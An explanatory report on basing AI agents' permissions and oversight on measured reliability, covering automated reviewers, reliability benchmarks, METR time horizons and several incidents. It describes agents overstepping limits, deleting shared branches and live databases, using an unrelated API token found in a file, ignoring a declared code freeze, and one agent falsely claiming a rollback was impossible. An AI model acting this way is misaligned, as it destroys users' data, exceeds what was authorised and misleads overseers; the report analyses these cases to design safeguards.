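# Permissions and human oversight for AI agents, set by their current reliability

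## What an agent is allowed to do and who checks it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools. At each step, the model requests an action, such as running a command, editing a file or issuing a refund. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to make its next request. Each request is known as a tool call. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can delete files or spend money by mistake, so somebody has to decide which tool calls it may make alone, which need a person's approval, and who monitors the calls that don't need approval. That decision depends on an estimate of how well the agent performs. People disagree about whether the estimate should describe the agent now in use or the better one they expect to have soon.

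### From a request to a deletion

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git and other software that stores a project's history, a branch is a named line of work that a programmer can develop apart from the main version and merge into it later. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of their names, and issued a command to delete the matching branches.

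The agent changed nothing when it listed the branch names on the server. But the programmer may have meant only the local branches, and the agent had already assumed otherwise. It made another assumption when it used a name pattern to pick out the old branches. "Old" could mean merged, untouched for six months, or left behind by a colleague who quit, and a branch's name is a poor test for any of these. The agent then sent the delete to the shared server, where deleting a branch removes it for the whole team. Anthropic doesn't mention the agent asking the programmer anything at any point.

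Anthropic attributes the deletion of the branches to overeagerness, meaning that the agent tried to help the user but went beyond what the user had authorised. The company distinguishes this from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared branch is its own. The two are hard to tell apart here, since the log entry also refers to a misinterpreted instruction. The distinction hardly matters for setting limits, because the branches are lost in both cases and Anthropic's defence in both is to block the action.

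### Where a check can act

The earliest limit on an agent is its permission scope, which is in force before the agent has produced anything. The scope is the set of actions and resources that the surrounding software lets the agent use, whatever the agent decides. For example, if the agent's login can read files on a shared server but can't delete them, the server rejects any delete command with an error message, and no one has to notice the attempt.

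A sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent to work in, takes this further. If the agent works on a copy of the project on a machine with no route to the server, the worst it can do is wreck the copy. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability and any tool that needs the network breaks the isolation. In the case of the branch request, a sandbox with no network would also have stopped a remote clean-up that the programmer wanted.

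Human approval requires a person to accept an agent's tool call before the software executes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Here the programmer would have seen the delete command and a choice to accept or refuse it. Whether that would have saved the branches depends on what else was on the screen. A command that contains a pattern may not show the names the pattern matches, and a programmer who has just asked for a clean-up has good reason to accept it. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues write that a key challenge for approval is giving the person enough context to understand what the action will do.

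An automated reviewer is a second model or program that allows or blocks an agent's action before the software carries it out. Claude Code has one in its auto mode. In this mode, tools that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project, since the programmer can check those later in the version history. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the reviewer, a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary.

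Both the listing and the delete are shell commands, so both would normally reach the reviewer. Anthropic intends the reviewer to stop the delete because the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have been thinking only of local branches. The reviewer misses some actions of this kind. When it blocks one, the agent keeps running and receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path. Here, the agent might list the candidate branches and ask the user about them. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the human. If the agent is running without an interface for asking anyone, the software ends the process.

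Monitoring means observing an agent's actions during or after a run so that someone can stop or correct it. Someone who reads the log an hour after a deletion is too late to prevent it, but may still be able to restore the branch if a colleague's machine holds a copy. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the work less than approval does. They add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. By that test, the listing can go in the ledger, and the remote delete needs a check before it happens.

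More than one party can put these checks in place. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases. The user could have withheld permission to spend, and the airline could have required a human's consent. In the case of the lost branches, the corresponding parties are the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the programmer who lent the agent a login, and whoever runs the server. Each can plausibly blame the others, which is one reason Shavit and colleagues want agreed baseline practices for each party.

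### Can it, does it reliably, may it

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. The branch agent was capable enough to find the branches and write a working pattern and a valid delete command. On a different project, the same run might have made a good demonstration.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does a task, and how bad its failures are. To assess it for branch clean-up, someone would have to count how often, over many clean-ups, the agent removed exactly the branches the programmer wanted gone. They would also have to examine each failure, because leaving a stale branch in place is a nuisance, but deleting a colleague's month of unmerged work is a serious loss. One bad incident or one good demonstration isn't enough evidence. The most common way to confuse being able to do a task with doing it reliably is to watch an agent succeed once and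 then give it a login.

Permission is separate from both. An agent might pick stale branches flawlessly and still have no right to delete them from another team's server. Permission also has two layers: what the permission scope allows and what the user has authorised. In the branch case, the scope allowed the delete, but the programmer had not authorised it. Anthropic tries to close that gap by instructing its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise a batch delete, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question.

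A second case from the same log illustrates all of these points. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The agent could cancel jobs, and picking by name similarity might even find the right one most of the time. But the user had never named that job, and it could have belonged to somebody else.

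### The principle and its rival

The principle to be tested is that an agent's authority should be based on how well that version of the agent has performed on the same kind of task under the same conditions. The rival view is that authority may be based on how well the next model is expected to perform.

An agent's track record is evidence mainly about the kind of task, the system and the setting it came from. Cleaning up local branches correctly a hundred times is weak evidence that an agent can safely clean up remote ones, where a mistake affects other people. A new model in the same product starts with little track record, and so, to a lesser degree, does the old model with new instructions or tools. A record earned on a one-person project with five clearly named branches does not carry over to a company repository with three hundred branches and no naming convention.

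A high score is also not enough to justify a permission under this principle. Shavit and colleagues hold that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transfer, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. Permissions therefore have to take into account how bad a failure would be as well as how often failures happen.

An alternative is to set permissions according to how reliable agents are expected to become. This is appealing because permission systems take time to build, and models change in the meantime. Two engineers can agree on every measurement of today's agent and still set different limits because one of them is planning for a future agent.

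### Where these ideas come from

Computer security has had half of this principle since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for systems that several people share. Most discussions of agents borrow the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason for it was to limit the damage from an accident or error, as in the branch case, though people now tend to read it as a defence against attackers.

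Two of their other principles apply to agents almost as directly. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until someone grants it, and the argument for this is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer writes a list of forbidden commands and forgets remote deletion, the agent can delete remote branches, and nobody finds out until it does. If the engineer instead writes a list of permitted commands and forgets remote deletion, the first programmer who needs it complains. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An agent takes the same shortcut when it treats yesterday's approval as covering a deletion today.

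Some designers had proposed reliably recording breaches instead of building more elaborate prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder replied that computer systems rarely used this approach, because it is hard to guarantee that a breach will be discovered and a clever attacker can undo the record. An overeager agent isn't an attacker in that sense, so the objection is weaker for the branch case than for a break-in, but it is still a reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

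Least privilege does not account for how well an agent performs. The rule ties access to what the job needs, so if the job is to delete remote branches, the agent gets the right to delete them, however badly it chooses which ones. The rule also works only if someone can say what the job needs, which is easier for a payroll program than for an agent given a typed request. The word "capability" can mislead here, because AI researchers use it for what a system can do, while the 1975 glossary defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access.

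*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is the usual source for the idea of levels of automation, a scale for sharing control between person and machine. The report is a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. In the condensed version of the scale that most later authors reprint, the human does everything at level 1, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels are the useful ones for agents. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports, which is roughly how a ledger that the user reads afterwards works.

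*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the scale's original table ran to three pages and that its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The paper also objects that a single number blurs two meanings of "autonomy", how far a machine can operate without help (what it "can" do) and how free it is from outside control (what it "may" do).

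The table holds up fairly well against the criticism, though, when it is applied as its title describes. It assigns a level to one step, so a coding agent doesn't need an overall level. The agent can list branches at level 7 and delete remote ones at level 5 within the same minute. The table has no rule for choosing the level, which Johnson and colleagues list among its faults. They also report that Sheridan and Verplank wanted intermediate levels as a way to get some of the benefit of fully autonomous devices, which did not exist for such demanding work in 1978 and which nobody yet knew how to build. Sheridan and Verplank expected better computers to take over certain human functions while increasing the demands on others.

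The 2023 white paper applied these ideas to AI agents built on language models. It first recommended that the company deploying an agent, or the agent's user, assess whether the agent can do the intended task reliably across the conditions it will meet in use. Shavit and colleagues described an early developer who built an agent for troubleshooting cloud services and tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. They added that good results on each part do not show that the agent can combine them reliably, since rare errors compound over a long sequence of actions. They saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Until such tests matured, they advised relying more on other safeguards, such as human approval for high-stakes actions.

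Their second practice covers requiring approval for consequential actions and banning some others outright. They came close to tying permissions to reliability. One of their open questions is how the agent's "empirical reliability" on a task, among other things, should decide which of its actions a person must approve, but they offered no formula for this.

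## How an agent's current reliability is measured

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of reliability measurements developed at Princeton University and applies them to agents built on 15 models.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that agents don't fit this definition yet. Nobody can list the requests an agent will receive, because users can type anything. The conditions change whenever someone updates the surrounding software or data. Failure is also ambiguous, since an agent can reach the right result by a route that its instructions forbid. Rabanser's group therefore replaces the single probability with measurements of four properties that recur in the safety standards of industries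 such as aviation and nuclear power.

The example of the deleted branches illustrates all four. Consistency is whether the agent would pick the same branches if the programmer made the same request five times. Robustness is whether it would still pick them if the programmer reworded the request as "get rid of stale branches" or if the server timed out on the first try. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence indicates whether it has picked the right branches. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much damage follows.

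### The Princeton tests

The study used two public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. From GAIA, it used 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group kept the other 26.

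Every agent attempted each task five times under identical settings. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, full of typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and again with a 20% chance of artificial faults such as failed logins and broken tools. In another round, they renamed data fields and changed formats. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, and had a separate model search the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

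The study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists scores for all 15 agents. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measurement | What it captures | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result across five identical runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
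| Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm | Mildness of the violations that do occur | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Broken tools caused most agents little trouble. Reworded requests caused more, mainly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different web search. This is less likely on τ-bench, because only a few database actions make sense for each request.

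The most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. The researchers calculated the harm score by grading the worst violation in each task where an agent broke a rule as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1), then subtracting the average weight from 1. Ten of the 15 agents score 0.50 or lower, which means the average weight of these violations is at least that of a medium one.

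The dashboard also has a combined safety score, which multiplies how often an agent breaks rules by how bad the violations are and subtracts the result from 1. One agent breaks a rule in 6% of tasks and has a harm score of 0.47, but still scores 0.97. Anyone deciding whether that agent may issue refunds should look at the 6% and the 0.47 separately. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average.

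### Two agents that are right 60% of the time

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run. Both get the same score on a benchmark that reports only average accuracy.

The Princeton consistency score distinguishes a steady agent, which either always solves a given task or always fails it, from an erratic one, whose results vary between runs. For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it (p = 1) or always fails it (p = 0), and 0 if the agent solves it in half the runs (p = 0.5). The steady agent therefore scores 1. The erratic agent, with p = 0.6 on every task, scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

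Permissions are much easier to set for an agent that consistently fails the same tasks. Once its overseers know which tasks those are, they can withhold them and let the agent do the rest alone. If an agent fails unpredictably, so that no set of tasks is safe to leave to it, someone has to check every result.

Measuring consistency does not replace measuring accuracy, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

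The study's preprint used a different, flawed formula. Its variance estimate overstates the spread of pass-or-fail results, by a quarter when there are five runs. Any task with a mixed record scored below zero, and the software then set the score to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got no more credit than one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the group switched to the present formula. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their post announcing the preprint. The range is now 55% to 87%, but the group also added models and changed the GAIA set-up, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

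The new formula also has a weakness. With only five runs per task, luck can make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. Such an agent will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by chance, and the task then scores 1. If the agent has a true 60% chance of success on every task, its expected score over five runs is about 0.23, well above the true value of 0.04. The Princeton University group explains that the score describes only the runs it observed and doesn't estimate a wider population. That is reasonable for comparing agents with one another, but the score is too high for setting permissions, which depends on how the agent will perform over the next hundred runs.

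Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to do a task, so their runs differ more. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order, which makes it harder to audit what an agent did.

### Every attempt and every step

Inconsistency matters more when an agent does the same job many times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes two common ways to score repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its pass@8 is practically 100%, but its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%.

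The choice between pass@8 and pass^8 depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that passes the tests. An airline that lets an agent issue eight refunds needs pass^8, because every attempt affects a real account.

Over five attempts at each task, the steady agent solves 60% of tasks at least once and the same 60% every time, while the erratic agent solves 99% at least once but only 8% every time.

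Real agents fall between the two. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each model 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model newer than any in the Princeton study, succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. An agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so Claude Opus 5 is much closer to the steady agent. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with publicly available weights, is closer to the erratic agent. It succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times.

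How an agent fails can matter more for permissions than its average success rate. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts, which Li and colleagues treat as statistically level with Claude Opus 5. But wrong updates, in which the agent successfully changed a record but left it in the wrong state, made up 8.3% of GPT-5.4's failures and 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's. That is about 2.9% and 0.7% of all attempts, a fourfold difference. These figures are approximate because each failure received only one label. The most common label covers failures to recover from a tool error, and in some of those the agent carried on as if the action had worked.

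Coding agents show a similar drop. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. Retrying doesn't always help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage analytical work, and on one type of routing decision, 11 of them never got a task right in all three attempts. The same failures recurred when the agents tried again. Whoever sets an agent's limits can respond to a recurring failure like this by no longer letting the agent make that type of decision.

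The same multiplication applies to the steps within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, since 0.99 to the hundredth power is 0.37. To have a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task, but neither assumption is quite true of agents. An agent can notice that a command failed and try another, which makes long tasks more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. It can also misread the request at the start and then carry out the next 99 steps correctly, but towards the wrong goal.

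The results from Li and colleagues suggest that a task's length accounts for only part of its difficulty. Their retail tasks take 4.4 actions on average and their car insurance tasks take 4.7, yet the average success rate across 14 models was 59% for retail and 33% for insurance. Hotel and travel bookings take 8.8 actions and had a 40% success rate. So the formula can't replace a test of the whole task. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors build up over long sessions as an open question.

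### Whether an agent can tell when it is failing

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can be good at one but not the other. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which results to check.

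Discrimination matters most for oversight because people can't check everything. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks and its supervisor has time to check 20. If the agent's confidence separates failures from successes perfectly, the supervisor can check the 20 least confident results and find every failure. If its confidence is no better than chance, the same amount of checking finds about four failures and misses the other 16 or so. The agent's accuracy is 80% in both cases. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter from Princeton University researchers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent that can't tell when it is likely to fail also can't hand over to a person at the right moment.

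Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even the improvement on τ-bench has limited practical use. When the researchers tested whether agents could raise their accuracy by skipping the tasks they were least sure of, most did no better than if they had skipped tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited, and only modestly. The most accurate of the 15 agents on the dashboard succeeds 80% of the time, but its discrimination score of 0.54 ties for the lowest and is barely better than chance.

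The researchers asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished, when the airline had already paid any refund. The scores are therefore better evidence about which finished work a person should review than about whether an agent would stop and ask before a risky action. Stopping to ask is probably harder, since the agent has less information before it acts than afterwards.

### Objections to the study

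The Princeton study's main finding is that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Part of that contrast arises because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, is close to its maximum for most agents. It is 0.92 for the agent ranked last and 0.94 for the agent ranked first, so that third of the score barely reflects differences between agents.

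Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, so the gap to a perfect score shrinks by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the ceiling and say their artificial faults cover only some of the disturbances an agent meets in real use. In their post on the preprint, they also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. A dashboard of past scores can't show whether more capable models will become reliable without special effort.

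A more basic objection is that measuring reliability separately is redundant, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that no current agent is near it. Below that level, two agents can have the same accuracy even though one is steady and the other erratic. In the post, they estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before its reliability stopped being a concern. They base this range on their own judgement, not on the experiments.

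The study also has no results for Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because its most recent model dates from May 2026. Newer models do not necessarily do better on every kind of work. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, seven percentage points lower than the older GPT-5.4.

Before publishing the final GAIA results, the researchers found and fixed three problems that could help agents get the correct answers. Agents could open a folder that had the answers in a file, and they could visit a website with a copy of the benchmark. The paths to some attachments also contained the benchmark's name, which revealed that the agent was taking a test. Accuracy scores from before the fixes may partly reflect copying.

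The study does not cover deliberate attacks. Its faults and rewordings are the kind that happen by accident, but an agent that reads web pages or emails can also come across text that somebody wrote to hijack it. A high score on the Princeton measures is no evidence that an agent would resist such an attack. The settings also favour the agents, because the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible. They warn that an agent set up for the best accuracy may need some of that randomness and so be less consistent.

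The hardest limitation to get around is that neither benchmark consists of the tasks a particular company wants done. Milletarì and Kundu show why more runs don't solve this. They treat the benchmark as a random sample from a wider population of tasks and ask how uncertain the average score is as an estimate for that population. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + σ²/N) / M

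where τ² is how much the agent's success rate differs from task to task, and σ² is how much the result differs between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the σ² part.

For the erratic agent, τ² is 0 and σ² is 0.24, so five runs on each of 26 tasks give a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which further runs would reduce. For the steady agent, τ² is 0.24 and σ² is 0, so the standard error is about 10 points, and repeating the same 26 tasks won't reduce it. Only adding tasks will, and that helps only if the tasks resemble the work the agent will do, because extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix, as Milletarì and Kundu warn.

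An agent's measured reliability can depend heavily on the mix of tasks tested. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance tasks, so an insurer relying on the retail figure would have greatly overestimated it. Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build internal evaluations from their own data and treat the published measures as a starting point. The number of trials needed to justify a wider permission depends on how much harm a failure would do.

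### The same model at a higher bar

A reliability figure also depends on the success rate required of the agent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports results for two success rates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the length of a task is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR gives an agent many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

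Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. On these tests, the model can do at least two days' work if its user accepts failure half the time, but only a morning's work if the user accepts failure one time in five.

Neither a 50% nor an 80% success rate is nearly high enough to let an agent delete other people's branches. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If the curve for Claude Mythos Preview kept its shape that far out, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. This extrapolation gives a sense of how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required success rate rises. METR expects horizons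 at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, though they would start from a much lower level.

The hours in a 16-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for a human, and agents usually work several times faster. METR says explicitly that such a horizon doesn't mean an agent can work unsupervised for 16 hours, though people often read it that way. An agent can also succeed reliably on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail reliably on others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was just over two hours. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody setting permissions for that agent would learn more from a list of the tasks in each third than from the horizon.

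The longest time horizons are also the least certain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is so wide because there are few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January take a human eight hours or more. METR's reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

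Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are too unlike real work for the graph to mean much. He draws on METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, and very few of the tasks punish mistakes. The last difference is the most serious for permissions, because a wrong command in a forgiving test wastes some of the agent's time, while the same command on a shared server can destroy a month of a colleague's work. His criticism is less damaging to the comparison between 50% and 80%, which uses the same tasks and changes only the required success rate.

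*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. Results were much weaker on the judgement tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent's record on work that a computer can check is therefore poor evidence of its reliability on other work.

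Figures from real work are scarcer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help, whatever their overall success rate. A success rate that includes the assisted runs measures the agent and its supervisor together, so using it to justify removing the supervisor would be a mistake.

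In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at newer internal data from OpenAI and Google in November. He concludes that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, and he has data from only two companies. But he gives a plausible explanation, which is that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can grade, so they leave out much of the mess of ordinary work. A company can include that mess by measuring from its own logs and counting a run as a success only if nobody had to step in.

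## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

Some runs will go wrong however carefully a company measures an agent's reliability, and the permission scope limits how much damage those runs can do. Software outside the model enforces this limit, so it holds whether a harmful command comes from a misread request, a wrong guess or a hijacking.

An instruction in the prompt gives weaker protection. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary". The model processes an instruction such as "Don't touch the production database" as text, along with the rest of its input. The instruction makes a deletion less likely, and instructions can also cover things that no permission system does, such as asking the user before guessing which branches they meant. But the agent may misread the instruction,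 give it too little weight, or fail to recognise that it is working on the production database, the live one that customers depend on.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit's agent builds and runs web applications from typed requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with it. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* is SaaStr's first-hand account. Lemkin had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code. After its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

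The freeze existed only in the conversation, because Replit had no way to enforce one. Replit also used the same database for development and the live app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent therefore had write access to live data whenever it worked on the app.

The agent then wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune reported.

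Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said that it should never have been possible. SaaStr accepted some of the blame for assuming that the databases were separate. The Stack was more critical of Lemkin in *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, pointing out that he never posted his full prompts, that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, and that "production" was an exaggerated term for a test project. Without the full prompts, outsiders can't check exactly what Lemkin told the agent. Reading the guide would have spared him some worry, but that doesn't explain why an agent doing development work could delete live data.

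Replit has since separated the two databases. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. That limit would have stopped the deletion no matter how many instructions the agent ignored. But the agent can no longer correct a wrong price in the live data, so a person has to switch on editing and fix it by hand.

The agent can still affect the live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the live one when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could lose data and waits for the user to accept them, but a user who accepts without reading the warning can lose the column's contents.

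### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its live data on a storage volume rented from the cloud company Railway.

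According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent then came across login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program use an online service on its owner's behalf. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane writes that he had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it worked for everything else too. The agent sent Railway a single request. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

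The backups seemed to be gone too, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

He wrote his account before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, adds that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The lasting harm was therefore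 several days of disruption, and reports that the data was permanently lost are out of date.

Crane blamed Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Railway, whose tokens he described as all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. He conceded that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

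The narrower tokens might not have saved the database, though. Crane needed his token to manage web domains, presumably for the live service, and a token limited to the production environment would still have reached the production volume. He needed a limit on operations, so that the token could change domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, but describes only the one for third-party apps as having permissions that detailed.

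Others blamed Crane. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that much of the internet sided against him. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collected opinions from security companies. An executive at Viakoo said that PocketOS had knowingly taken a risk to save time and money, while one at Darktrace asked how much responsibility model providers bore. Viakoo and Darktrace both sell security products, so they benefit if customers conclude that they need more protection. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

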